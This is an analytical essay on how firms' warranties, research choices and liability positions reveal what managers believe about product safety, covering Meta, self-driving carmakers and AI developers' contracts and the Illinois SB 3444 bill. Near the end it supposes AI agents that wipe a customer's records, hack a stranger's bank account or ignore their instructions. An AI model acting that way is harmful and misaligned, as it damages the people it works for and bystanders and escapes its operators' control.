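Much of the evidence against Meta came from its own researchers. The day after the first article about the leak, Zuckerberg emailed senior executives to ask whether the company should change how it studied social issues. Digitpatrox's *Zuckerberg considered changing how Meta studies social issues* quotes his remark that Apple "doesn't seem to study any of this stuff", which he thought had worked "surprisingly well for them". He also thought that YouTube seemed to be ignoring such issues on purpose, and that Meta deserved credit for studying them.

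A company can have a financial reason not to study whether its product is harmful. Suppose managers think there is a 30% chance that a feature harms teenagers, and removing it would cost $2 billion. If it is harmful, they expect to pay $1 billion in damages, or $5 billion if plaintiffs can produce a study proving that the company knew. Without a study, the expected cost is 30% of $1 billion, or $300 million. With one, there is a 30% chance that they will find harm and have to spend $2 billion removing the feature, an expected cost of $600 million. Not doing the study therefore saves an expected $300 million, even if the study is free. The managers would then release the feature with no study in their files, while privately believing there is a 30% chance that it harms teenagers.

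If the company instead has to pay $5 billion for the harm whether or not it knew, skipping the study costs $1.5 billion on average, while running it still costs $600 million. Strict liability therefore encourages companies to investigate, whereas penalties that depend on proof of knowledge discourage it. Negligence law also encourages investigation to some extent, because a jury can blame a company for a danger it should have looked for.

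Meta continued its research after Zuckerberg's email. One vice president, Javier Olivan, replied that continuing was "the responsible thing to do", but suggested limiting it to problems that already showed a clear correlation with use of Meta's products. Another executive drew up options that went as far as disbanding the teams that studied sensitive topics. The company chose to centralize them instead, which gave it more control over who could see their work. Meta says it still studies teenagers' well-being.

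In 2020, Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen on Project Mercury, which asked people to stop using Facebook. Those who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025). The plaintiffs say Meta then called off further work and blamed the findings on negative media coverage of the company. One employee insisted that the study showed a causal effect on social comparison. Another worried that keeping quiet would resemble the tobacco companies' silence about cigarettes.

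Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said instead that Project Mercury was a pilot to test whether researchers could overcome "expectation effects", and that Meta ended it because they could not (Legal Reader). People who quit Facebook know that they have quit, and may report feeling better because they expect to. This is a real weakness. The original plan was also for people to stay off for a month, so a one-week result fits Stone's account of a pilot. But the flaw left open whether quitting Facebook makes people feel better, and a company that wanted the answer could have tried another design. Merck paid for a three-year placebo trial of Vioxx even though a bad result could lose it billions of dollars in sales.

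Meta's handling of children under 13, whom it bans from its platforms, is the clearest case of a company avoiding knowledge. The US law on children's online data applies to a general-audience service once it actually knows that a user is under 13. According to the school districts' brief, Meta's staff discussed not asking users whether they were under 13, because the company would have to delete the accounts of those who said yes. Its leaders also decided in 2020 not to build software to detect such users. When the singer JoJo Siwa told Mosseri that she had joined Instagram at eight, he replied that he did not want to know. He later told the Senate that this was a missed opportunity.

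Outsiders therefore can't treat a lack of alarming documents as a sign that a company believes its product is safe. Zuckerberg's complaint about Apple and YouTube was self-serving but partly right. Meta's studies, like the carmakers' written risk analyses, can make the company look worse than rivals that never investigated.

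## Warranties and accepted liability as signals of safety

A company's advance promise to pay for the harm its product does can be better evidence of what its managers believe than the product's release, but only if a company with a dangerous product would find the promise too expensive to make. Outsiders can ask whether a company will make this promise even if it has avoided studying a danger and so has no incriminating studies for them to find.

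### A warranty that works and one that doesn't

Suppose two firms sell electric heaters, and an accident with either heater costs its owner $5,000. Managers at one firm know that 1% of its heaters will cause an accident, and managers at the other know that 4% will. Buyers can't tell the heaters apart, but they would pay $100 more for one they believed was safe. Both firms make money by selling heaters, so both release them, and buyers can't learn from the releases which heater is safer.

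Each firm could also offer to pay the $5,000 after any accident. If this warranty convinced buyers that a heater was safe, the firm would gain $100 per heater before paying any claims. The safe firm would expect to pay $50 per heater in claims, leaving it $50 better off. The unsafe firm would expect to pay $200, so it offers no warranty, and buyers can infer that a heater with a warranty is safe. If firms can cap the payout at $1,000, however, the unsafe firm expects to pay only $40 and offers the warranty too.

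| | Safe firm (1% accidents) | Unsafe firm (4% accidents) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain per heater from seeming safe | $100 | $100 |
| Expected payout with no cap | $50 | $200 |
| Does it offer the warranty? | Yes | No |
| Expected payout with a $1,000 cap | $10 | $40 |
| Does it offer the capped warranty? | Yes | Yes |

The bound p < B/L applies here too, with the $100 gain as B and the promised payout as L. A promise of $5,000 shows that the firm's managers put the risk of an accident below 2%, while a promise of $1,000 shows only that they put it below 10%. In this market, the unsafe firm would also offer a warranty capped at any amount under $2,500, so such a warranty wouldn't signal safety. Buyers would eventually notice that every heater had one and stop paying the full $100 extra for it. But if half the firms were safe, a heater with a warranty might still sell for $50 more than one without,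 so the unsafe firm would keep offering a $1,000 warranty at an expected cost of $40.

*No Pain, No Gain* (Kirmani and Rao, 2000), a review of research on how firms signal quality, explains that even heavy advertising can be evidence of quality if the seller needs customers to come back, because a seller of bad products won't earn back what it spent on the ads. Advertising is poor evidence of safety when accidents are rare. Of every 100 people who buy the unsafe heater, 96 will have no accident and may buy another. A warranty can signal safety without repeat customers, but only if buyers can enforce it.

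Some warranties are capped in practice even though their contracts state no cap. Golding's *Warranties as Signals of Product Quality* studies markets in which some buyers never claim. If only a quarter of the heaters' owners would claim, the unsafe firm's $5,000 promise costs it $50 per heater instead of $200, and it can afford to make it. Similarly, a firm that would run out of money after paying $1,000 per accident has in effect capped its promise at that amount.

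Existing law also affects how much a promise reveals. If courts already make both firms pay $4,000 of the $5,000, a promise to pay everything adds only $1,000, and the unsafe firm will make that promise too. Outsiders should therefore judge a promise by how much it adds to what the company would owe anyway. When courts already impose this liability, the release itself is better evidence, because the unsafe firm expects to pay $160 for each heater it sells and may decide not to sell any.

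For a warranty to signal safety, buyers must also be able to prove that the product caused the harm. Kirmani and Rao describe a light bulb with a 1,000-hour warranty, which few people will enforce because nobody counts the hours. Merck could have offered to pay for every heart attack that Vioxx caused without much risk, since hardly any patient could have shown that the drug caused their heart attack. The heater warranty works because a fire is easy to see and to trace to the heater.

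### Spence and Grossman on guarantees and silence

Michael Spence applied his signaling theory to product guarantees in 1977. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) summarizes Spence's model. In this model, many firms compete, their production costs depend on quality, and buyers differ in how much they dislike risk. Firms with better products offer larger guarantees, so buyers who know how the two are related can infer quality from the size of the guarantee. Buyers of a new kind of product may not know this relationship, because nobody has yet seen which guarantees go with which failures.

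Grossman wanted to know whether a monopolist could mislead buyers who would deal with it only once. He started with facts that buyers can easily check after the purchase, such as the number of apples in a box. Suppose a box holds up to 100 apples and sellers can't lie on the label. A seller with 60 apples gains by printing "at least 60", because buyers will pay more than they would for an unlabeled box. The same reasoning applies to every seller with any apples, so buyers should assume that an unlabeled box is empty.

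The same thing can happen with safety tests. Suppose carmakers know their own test scores, which are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and can publish them truthfully at no cost. If buyers assumed that silent carmakers averaged 50, every carmaker above 50 would publish. The remaining silent carmakers would then average 25, so every carmaker above 25 would publish. This would continue until only the worst stayed silent, so buyers would be right to treat silence as a sign of a low score.

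This reasoning holds only if disclosure is cheap and buyers know that the seller has the information. If publishing a score costs a carmaker as much as it would gain from ten extra points, carmakers with scores below 20 will keep quiet. If half the carmakers never ran the test, and buyers can't tell which ones, a carmaker that scored below about 41 can keep quiet and pass for one of them. Silence is therefore weaker evidence of danger in an industry where companies can avoid testing, as social media companies could.

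Sellers can't always describe quality in a way that buyers can check, but buyers can usually see whether a product has broken down. Grossman shows that in this case a monopolist that offers less than a full warranty reveals that its product is unreliable. If a working machine is worth $1,000 to a buyer and a broken one is worth nothing, a warranty that pays $1,000 for a breakdown makes the buyer willing to pay $1,000 however unreliable the machine is. A seller whose machines break 1% of the time keeps an average of $990 per machine, and one whose machines break 20% of the time keeps $800.

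Suppose a seller offers the machine for $900 with no warranty. The reliable seller would not do this, because it could earn $990 with the warranty. Only a seller whose machines break more than 10% of the time would prefer the $900, and such a machine is worth less than $900 to the buyer. A buyer who works this out will refuse the offer. Every seller in Grossman's model therefore ends up offering a full warranty.

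Unlike in Spence's result, a full warranty that every seller offers doesn't distinguish reliable machines from unreliable ones. Grossman's buyers don't need to know the difference, because they receive $1,000 of value either way, but a bystander whom the machine might injure does, and learns nothing from the warranty. The unsafe heater firm declined to offer a warranty only because its customers would pay at most $100 extra for one, less than its expected claims.

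Grossman's result on full warranties also assumes that buyers can't affect whether the product breaks. Buyers may take less care if they know someone else will pay, a problem called moral hazard. Kirmani and Rao mention evidence that insurance claims rose for cars with airbags, perhaps because their drivers became less careful. Companies have good reason to limit their promises in such cases, even if they trust their products. The economists Andrew Daughety and Jennifer Reinganum note in *Everybody Out of the Pool* that real warranties generally cover only repair, replacement or a refund. If a company promises to replace a broken toaster but promises nothing about fires, that doesn't show that it expects fires.

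### What the price can show

Even when a product has no warranty, buyers may infer how safe it is from its price. Daughety and Reinganum (1995) modeled this inference in *Product Safety*. In their model, whether a high or a low price signals safety depends on how much of the harm the law makes the company pay for.

In the model, a safer product costs more to make but leads to fewer claims. If p is the chance that a unit injures someone and L is what the company pays for each injury, a unit costs the company

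c(1 − αp) + pL,

where c is the production cost of a perfectly safe unit and α measures how much the company saves by making it less safe. More danger lowers the total cost if L is less than αc and raises it if L is greater.

Suppose the safe heater costs $30 more to build than the dangerous one and causes three fewer accidents per 100 heaters. The extra cost is then $1,000 per accident avoided, which is αc in the formula. If firms must pay $500 per accident, the safe heater saves its maker $15 in claims but still costs $15 more overall. The safe firm can then signal safety with a high price. The high price reduces sales, which would hurt the unsafe firm more because it earns more on each heater. If firms must pay $3,000 per accident, the safe heater saves $90 in claims and is $60 cheaper overall. The safe firm then signals safety with a low price, which attracts many customers and exposes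 it to many possible claims that the unsafe firm could not afford.

An outsider therefore has to know the liability rule to judge whether a low price suggests that a product is safe or unsafe. If L equals αc, safe and unsafe products cost the same overall, and the outsider cannot tell them apart by price.

The liability rule also affects which products reach the market. Daughety and Reinganum find that when L is below αc, more dangerous products earn higher profits, and a company may keep looking for a new design because its current one is too safe to be worth selling. When L is above αc, a company that has not yet developed its product may want the government to set a minimum safety standard. The standard would rule out the most dangerous products, so the company would not have to cut its price as far to show that its own is safe. A company's support for regulation can therefore reflect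 commercial interest and is not necessarily an admission that its products are dangerous.

The model has one seller, strict liability and no risk of bankruptcy. Real prices also depend on rivals, fashion and the cost of materials, and buyers rarely know a company's costs. In markets unlike the model's, a low price alone is weak evidence of what managers believe about safety.

### Do better warranties go with more reliable products?

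If warranties work as signals, products with generous ones should break less often. *Are Warranties Accurate Signals of Product Reliability* (Wiener, 1985) compared warranties with Consumer Reports reliability ratings for several kinds of consumer goods and found that the two were related. Kelley found the same in 1988. But 1981 studies by Priest and by Gerner and Bryant did not support the claim that warranties accurately signal reliability. Menezes, in *Developing and Measuring the Concept of Warranty Premium*, cites work by Garvin showing that in some categories, less reliable products had more generous warranties.

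Such conflicting results are unsurprising, because companies also offer warranties for reasons other than high quality. A warranty is insurance, which buyers want more if they expect breakdowns. Guajardo, Cohen and Netessine, in *Service Competition and Product Quality in the U.S. Automobile Industry*, estimate that the median American car buyer would pay about $850 for an extra year of warranty, and that warranties matter more to buyers when a car's quality is lower. Any carmaker that expects to spend less than $850 per car on repairs that year can profit by adding it. A maker of mediocre cars may therefore have more reason to offer a long warranty than a maker of excellent ones. A cheap product may also be cheap to repair. If it breaks four times as often as a better one but each repair costs a quarter as much, both makers pay the same in claims.

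Chu and Chintagunta (2009), in *Quantifying the Economic Value of Warranties in the U.S. Server Market*, measured how much companies gain from offering warranties for these other reasons. They studied the basic warranties on computer servers, which lasted for similar periods across manufacturers, so buyers could learn little about quality by comparing them. They modeled how businesses chose servers and how different warranties would have changed the results. According to Lázár (2014), in *Quantifying the Economic Value of Warranties*, a survey of this research, manufacturers' profits from 1999 to 2004 would have been about 17% lower if every server had come with only three months of cover, the shortest period on the market, and about 14% lower if every server had come with two years. Companies earned more by offering a range of warranties, since customers who worried most about breakdowns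 would choose longer cover and pay more for it. A manufacturer could therefore have good reason to offer a warranty whatever its managers believed about its servers.

Chu and Chintagunta tested the signaling theory more directly in a 2011 study of servers and cars. For cars, they used two measures from Consumer Reports: an overall quality score out of 100, and a five-point score for avoiding accidents, based on tests of features such as braking and emergency handling. They examined whether cars with longer warranties scored better, after controlling for price and other features. Lázár reports that cars with longer powertrain warranties, which cover parts such as the engine and transmission, had higher quality scores, but only when the researchers did not also control for the manufacturer. Chu and Chintagunta concluded that a warranty does not signal quality when buyers can go by the brand.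 They found support for the insurance theory, because the length of the warranties people bought varied with age and income much as their attitudes to risk would predict.

The finding is weaker evidence against signaling than it seems. Some manufacturers in the study, including Audi, BMW and Mercedes-Benz, gave every model the same length of warranty. A company-wide warranty would signal differences between manufacturers, and controlling for the manufacturer removes those differences. Someone who has never heard of a brand might still learn a good deal from its warranty, though it adds little for people who already know which brands are reliable.

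Choi and Ishii's 2010 study of American household car purchases from 1998 to 2002 supports this. Buyers valued a long warranty much less if they had owned the brand before, and more if Consumer Reports had not rated the car. Both results make sense if people use warranties to judge cars they know little about. Choi and Ishii found no sign that more cautious households, judged by their spending on other insurance, valued warranties more. But the study measured what buyers took warranties to mean, and buyers can be wrong. Brand reputation also limited a warranty's effect on buyers. Hyundai's powertrain warranty was two years longer than Honda's in 1998, but this did not make up for Honda's better reputation. In an experiment that Kirmani and Rao cite, warranties worked as signals only for firms that already had a good name.

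Hardly any of this research is about safety. Carmakers' warranties cover a new transmission but not a passenger's injuries, and a reliable car can still protect people badly in a crash. The studies show that a promise to pay for repairs is sometimes decent evidence of reliability. To learn what managers believe about the risk of injury, outsiders need promises to pay for injuries, which companies have rarely made voluntarily.

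### Carmakers' promises about automated driving

Some carmakers have promised to accept liability for crashes that happen while their cars are driving themselves. A carmaker has good reason not to pay for every crash in an ordinary car, because an owner who doesn't bear the cost might drive recklessly, a problem known as moral hazard. When software is driving, the carmaker controls most of what determines the risk, so a company that trusts its software has less reason to refuse liability.

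In 2015, Volvo's chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, promised that the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was in autonomous mode. Erik Coelingh, a Volvo safety engineer, said that if the company made a mistake in its brakes or software, "it is not reasonable to put the liability on the customer" (IEEE Spectrum's *Why You Shouldn’t Worry About Liability for Self-Driving Car Accidents*). In the same week, Google and Mercedes-Benz made a narrower promise to accept liability if their technology was at fault (The Christian Science Monitor's *Who's at fault when a self-driving car crashes*).

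The difference in wording could be worth a lot of money. Product liability law already makes a company pay for many defects in its technology, so the promise from Google and Mercedes may have added little to what they already owed. Volvo's wording could also cover crashes in which nobody can find a defect. It would help injured pedestrians and people in other cars, whereas an ordinary warranty protects only the buyer. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* that market forces add to the pressure from liability to prevent accidents involving a company's own product and customers, but put too little pressure on it to prevent catastrophic accidents that harm others. Trout has an interest in the subject because he works for a company that insures AI, but the point is standard in economics. A promise to outsiders is more informative because the company has fewer other reasons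 to protect them.

Volvo's pledge to pay for crashes cost it nothing in 2015, because it was not yet selling a car that could drive itself without supervision. If the technology had turned out badly, Volvo could have declined to sell it. Volvo also had a reason to make the pledge besides confidence in its engineering. Volvo Cars' *US urged to establish nationwide Federal guidelines for autonomous driving* shows that Samuelsson was in Washington to urge regulators to settle the rules for self-driving cars, and the pledge would have helped his case. The pledge would become strong evidence of Volvo's confidence only once Volvo released a self-driving car and kept its promise, since it would then have to pay for every crash.

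Mercedes released such a system, called Drive Pilot. Engineers classify automated driving by levels. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road at all times. At Level 3, the car drives itself under certain conditions and the driver can look away, but must take over when the car signals. Dnistran (2026), in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*, reports that Mercedes became the first carmaker to offer a Level 3 system in the United States when it introduced Drive Pilot there in late 2023.

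Drive Pilot worked only in highway traffic jams, at up to 40 miles per hour, according to Slashdot's *Mercedes Temporarily Scraps Its Level 3 'Eyes-off' Driving Feature*. Mercedes later raised the limit in Germany to 95 kilometers per hour (59 miles per hour). Particle News' *Mercedes-Benz Pauses Level 3 Drive Pilot, Refocuses on City-Capable Level 2 Assist* adds that the system needed mapped roads, daylight, clear weather, readable lane lines and often another car in front, and that it cost about $2,500 a year.

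These limits made the system safer, but they also made accepting liability cheaper. Suppose a subscriber pays the $2,500 and uses the system for 1,000 miles a year, and a serious crash would cost the company $5 million. Leaving aside its other costs, the company makes money if it expects fewer than one such crash per 2 million miles. If the same fee covered all 12,000 miles the subscriber drives in a year, the company would make money only if it expected fewer than one per 24 million. Slow crashes also do less damage. If the average crash in a traffic jam cost the company $500,000, it would make money on the original 1,000 miles if it expected fewer than one per 200,000 miles. A company that accepts liability under such conditions may believe its software is excellent, or only that the software can follow another car through a traffic jam.

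A company's promise to accept liability while its system is driving may not cover a crash that happens just after the system hands control back to the driver. A system is most likely to hand over in situations it can't manage, so the promise's worth as a signal of safety depends partly on how the company treats those crashes.

Mercedes paused Drive Pilot in January 2026. The revised S-Class sedan launched without it, and S&P Global (2026) expected Mercedes to drop it from the updated EQS too. Particle News reports that the company blamed middling demand and high costs. Stellantis shelved its own Level 3 system in 2025, also citing cost and limited customer interest. So the withdrawal is only weak evidence that Mercedes had come to believe Drive Pilot was dangerous.

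Mercedes is instead selling a new Level 2 system that works in cities, where there are pedestrians, cyclists and junctions, but the driver has to pay attention throughout. S&P Global lists the shift of liability from drivers to carmakers at Level 3 among the reasons companies are moving back to advanced Level 2 systems. Mercedes was willing to let its software drive unsupervised on slow highways, but so far not in cities. This suggests that its managers think city driving is riskier, although regulation and cost could also explain the difference. WardsAuto reports that the company is developing a Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 miles per hour. If Mercedes sells that system and accepts liability for it, that will be much better evidence of confidence than accepting liability in traffic jams was.

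Tesla has taken a different position with its driver-assistance systems, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised). It tells owners that they must supervise the car and remain responsible for it. By Grossman's reasoning, this refusal to accept liability is unfavorable evidence about how well the cars would drive alone, though it adds little because Tesla already tells owners that the car needs supervision. Tesla may also believe that its systems are safe with an attentive driver and still not want to pay for the mistakes of inattentive ones. The refusal is more informative when the company or its executives suggest that the car can manage without help, because a firm that believed this could expect to pay for few crashes.

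A court can make a company pay for harm that the company never promised to cover. In 2019, the driver of a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, was using Autopilot when he bent down to look for his phone. The car went through an intersection and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing nearby, and badly injuring her boyfriend. Tesla blamed the driver, who had his foot on the accelerator. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla. The company said it would appeal.

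The verdict is weak evidence of what Tesla's managers believed in 2019, because jurors decided the case years later, knowing the crash had happened. But like the verdicts against Meta, it raised the expected cost of selling, so Tesla's later sales are somewhat better evidence of confidence. A broad promise can also add a lot to ordinary liability. Under a pledge like Volvo's, the carmaker would have owed the victims of this crash the full $129 million in compensation, three times the share the jury assigned to Tesla. A company that could pay such claims would be unlikely to make that promise for all roads and all weather unless its managers expected very few crashes.

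## What liability AI developers accept and resist

AI developers usually promise to take over the case and pay the damages if a business customer is sued over copied material in a model's output. But their contracts typically cap other claims at about a year's fees, and OpenAI has backed a bill that would protect developers from lawsuits over disasters that kill 100 people or more. Critics ask why companies that call their models safe won't accept liability for them.

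### What the contracts cover

Anthropic promises in its *Commercial Terms of Service* to defend paying business customers against claims that Claude's output or training data violates intellectual property rights, and to pay any judgment. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google Cloud make similar promises, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI caps these payments.

Each company attaches conditions to its protection. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), customers lose it if they ignore the safety features OpenAI provides, modify the output or combine the output with another company's product. Microsoft requires customers to leave its content filters on. Google's promise covers only paid services, according to the clause in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*. Anthropic won't pay if the output contains a patented invention or if the customer uses the output in a way that infringes a trademark.

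The companies limit what they will pay for most other losses. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) sets the limit for individual ChatGPT users, and ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in such documents, reports Google's limit for individuals.

| Contract | Most the company will pay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, business customers | "Fees paid by Customer for the Services in the previous 12 months" |
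| OpenAI, business customers | The total the customer paid "during the twelve months immediately prior to the event" |
| OpenAI, individuals | A year's payments for the service or "one hundred dollars ($100)", whichever is greater |
| Google, individuals | A year's fees or "$200", whichever is greater |
| Google Cloud, products still in preview | "$25,000" or the contract's usual limit, whichever is lower |

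Anthropic applies its liability cap even to claims of negligence and strict product liability, and to damage that was foreseeable. OpenAI lifts its cap for business customers if it was grossly negligent or acted willfully. That wording comes from a 2025 contract, but ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) shows the same exceptions in the current version. Large customers may be able to negotiate better terms than these standard ones.

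Suppose a retailer pays $50,000 a year for an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, and the agent wipes the retailer's order records, causing a $5 million loss. If the contract caps the developer's liability at $50,000, the retailer could recover at most 1% of its loss. If the developer makes $15,000 a year from the contract, then by the bound p < B/L, selling the agent is profitable as long as the yearly chance of such an accident is below 30%. Without the cap, the chance would have to be below 0.3%. So a sale on these terms reveals very little about how reliable the developer thinks its agent is.

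The companies' terms also cover AI agents. OpenAI tells users of its agentic features, "You are responsible for actions they take". Google Cloud extended its ban on high-risk uses to AI agents in October 2026, according to ConductAtlas.

Microsoft resists liability the most. Customers who use its online services where a failure could kill or seriously injure someone do so at their own risk, and must cover Microsoft's costs if victims sue it. This obligation has no limit and includes even "claims based in strict liability or that Microsoft was negligent". If a hospital ran its intensive care alarms on a Microsoft service and a fault killed a patient, the hospital would owe Microsoft whatever the patient's family won from the company.

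### Why copyright and not other harms

Developers sometimes accept liability for harms they have good reason to expect, such as copyright claims. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. It still indemnifies its customers against copyright claims, so its acceptance of that liability can't mean that it thinks such claims are unlikely.

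Copyright losses are easier to limit. A developer chooses its training data and can filter out long copied passages. US law also sets a maximum on the damages a court can award per work when the owner hasn't proved an actual loss, and the contracts exclude many cases that depend on what the customer does. In this respect, the indemnity resembles Mercedes' promise to accept liability in slow highway traffic, where the company controlled most of what could go wrong.

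The promise to cover copyright claims against customers may also cost a developer less than it seems. Copyright owners can sue the developer directly, and often do, so its customers' cases add only part of its total copyright costs. In 2023, Google presented its indemnity as a reason for businesses to use its AI products without worrying about copyright. A developer that expected many claims could still profit from the promise if it brought in enough customers.

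Some losses from a model's mistakes depend heavily on how the customer uses the model. The same wrong answer might waste a student's afternoon or lead an engineer to misjudge the load on a bridge. Even a developer certain that its model made only one serious mistake in a million answers wouldn't know what that mistake would cost. Liability caps therefore suggest that developers can't tell how large these losses could be, but they don't show how likely developers think the losses are.

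Companies also cap their liability when their products are harmless. ConductAtlas found clauses of this general type on 281 of the 343 platforms it tracks, or 82%, including the retailer Target. Microsoft's clause on high-risk uses applies to its online services in general, not just to AI. Nearly all companies use such clauses, whether their products are safe or unsafe, so an outsider learns little from finding one in an AI developer's contract.

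A liability cap also binds only the people who agreed to it. If a customer's AI agent hacks into a stranger's bank account, the stranger can sue the developer for the full loss. A contract can change who pays for such claims, as Microsoft's does, but the law determines whether the stranger can win. Developers' positions on legislation are therefore more relevant than their contracts to the disasters their executives warn about.

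### The Illinois bills

In February 2026, Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, a bill that would protect AI developers from liability for "critical harms". These are events in which a model kills or seriously injures at least 100 people or destroys at least $1 billion of property, or materially helps someone who does (PPC Land, 2026). The harm must come either from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

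The protection would cover developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations or more than $100 million worth of computing. A developer would have to publish a safety protocol and a report on the model before releasing it. It would lose the protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

OpenAI supported the bill. Caitlin Niedermeyer of its policy team testified that differing state rules could create friction "without meaningfully improving safety". Anthropic opposed the bill, although it would have protected Anthropic too. Anthropic's head of state government relations called the protection a "get-out-of-jail-free card" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*).

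Anthropic instead backed SB 3261, which would make developers publish plans for public safety and child protection. Developers would also be liable if a model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. For catastrophes, which the bill defines as incidents that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people, it would set up a reporting system. So Anthropic accepted new liability for harm to children, but for catastrophes it defended the existing law and did not ask for strict liability.

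Under SB 3444, a careless developer could owe $900 million for damage just below the threshold and nothing for damage of $1.1 billion. The bill would remove most of L in the bound for the largest disasters, so a release would reveal even less than it does now about whether managers thought a disaster was likely.

The exception for recklessness would also make a company's private safety belief the main question in court. Recklessness generally means ignoring a serious risk that one knows about. Managers would keep the protection if they sincerely thought the risk was negligible, or if no victim could prove they knew it was large. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that intent would be very hard to prove, and that the law on highly dangerous activities doesn't usually consider a company's state of mind. A rule like this also gives managers a reason to avoid putting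 risk estimates in writing, much as Meta's executives had reason to avoid research on teenagers. The published safety protocol would only partly counter this incentive, because developers could redact it.

OpenAI's support is some evidence that it considers a critical harm possible, since protection against an impossible event is worthless. But its executives have already said in public that AI could be catastrophic, so this adds little. A developer might also want the protection because it expects people to blame it for disasters it didn't cause.

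Anthropic's opposition was a less costly signal than it looks if the bill was going to fail anyway, because the company was then rejecting a benefit it would not have received. Scott Wisor, of the advocacy group Secure AI Project, gave the bill a slim chance of passing and said that 90% of people polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. Suppose the protection was worth $1 billion to Anthropic and its opposition cut the bill's chance of passing by one percentage point. Opposing the bill then had an expected cost of $10 million, which a company might gladly spend on its reputation.

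By mid-April, Cunningham himself thought it "highly unlikely" that the final bill would include sweeping relief from liability. OpenAI then told Politico that it would keep working with states on a consistent safety framework, with penalties for non-compliance like those in California and New York. This is softer than its testimony for the bill, but it doesn't amount to accepting liability for catastrophes.

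An outsider who ranked OpenAI's and Anthropic's confidence by their contracts would get the opposite order from one who ranked it by their positions on SB 3444. OpenAI's business contract is more generous than Anthropic's about gross negligence, yet OpenAI backed the bill, which would have reduced its liability to the public. The difference between the contracts is probably smaller in practice, because California law, which governs both companies' standard American contracts, restricts how far a company can limit its liability for deliberate harm.

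### New pressure from Washington and the European Union

*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that in October 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks supported making developers financially responsible for the safety of their products. Both oppose new AI regulation and argue that existing liability law would work better. After Anthropic disclosed a breach that month, the administration's AI task force warned developers to report incidents immediately and to "remedy any and all harm".

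The cost of this threat is hard to estimate because few court decisions settle who pays when an agent causes damage. The developer who trained the agent and the customer who gave it instructions can each blame the other. Legal experts told Eastland that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws may be too weak for the government's purpose. While the law is this uncertain, a developer can tell Congress that it accepts responsibility under existing law without committing to pay for much.

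The European Union's new product liability directive applies to products put on the market from December 9, 2026, and counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but doesn't have to show that the maker was careless. If the maker withholds evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court can presume that the product was defective. The maker can't limit this liability by contract, so a $100 cap would not protect a company whose chatbot had injured a European.

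The directive covers death, injury and damage to private property, but not a company's lost profits. A maker can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed that defense. The defense could matter a great deal for AI models, whose behavior sometimes surprises their developers.

Once the directive applies, a developer's decision to keep selling in Europe will be slightly better evidence that it expects few injuries there. Withholding a model from Europe while selling it elsewhere would be weak evidence of worry, because technology companies have also delayed European launches over privacy and competition rules.

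### Should a confident developer accept strict liability?

One argument treats a developer's acceptance of liability like a product warranty, as a sign that the company believes its product is safe. If a company thinks its model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing $10 billion in harm, its expected cost from strict liability for that harm is $10,000. Under this argument, a company that refuses to accept such a small cost must privately think the chance is much higher.

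Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants the law to hold developers of advanced AI strictly liable. He told Politico that developers need the threat of liability as an "incentive to worry" about the risks. He thinks negligence law is too weak, because a developer could take every precaution a court would expect and still release a model that nobody knows how to make safe. The victims would then have no careless act to point to. Under strict liability, the developer would have to consider the danger that remained after its precautions, and whether to release the model at all.

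Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI in the Trump White House in 2025, opposes strict liability. He objects to having judges and juries make policy for a general-purpose technology one lawsuit at a time. He would instead have the government license private bodies to set safety standards and certify the developers that meet them. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models.

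Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, would instead develop negligence law. Courts could ask whether a developer had tested its model and guarded against misuse as well as a reasonable developer would, and could expect more as safety methods improved. A developer that fell behind the industry's best practice would risk having to pay damages. A company that readily accepted this rule would show confidence in its precautions, but it might still think its model dangerous.

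Developers who reject the challenge can give several reasons that have nothing to do with doubts about their models. One is that courts make mistakes. Suppose the company in the example expects one $1 billion lawsuit a year over harm its model didn't cause, and thinks it has a 1% chance of wrongly losing. These mistakes would cost it an average of $10 million a year, a thousand times as much as the harm it expects its model to cause. Negligence trials go wrong too, and jurors in them have to judge the developer's care knowing that a disaster followed. Strict liability removes that question, but it also removes the developer's chance to win by proving it was careful, which could save it when a jury is wrong about what caused the harm.

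Lawsuits are also expensive to win. A thousand cases at $500,000 each in legal fees would cost a developer $500 million even if it won them all. Merck won most of its early Vioxx trials and still paid $4.85 billion to end the litigation. This objection is weaker against a legal rule that clearly limits who can sue, but a developer asked to make an open-ended promise has reason to worry about these costs.

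Misuse is a less convincing excuse for refusing liability, because a product's safety includes how it behaves when careless or malicious people use it. A developer can trust its model and still distrust some of its users, and customers might take less care if they knew the developer would pay. But a developer that refuses liability because it expects criminals to build weapons with its model reveals a belief that releasing the model could cause serious harm. The excuse is weaker still for agents that act for hours with little supervision. Volvo offered to pay for crashes in autonomous mode because its software would be driving, and a developer has similar control over an agent that ignores its instructions.

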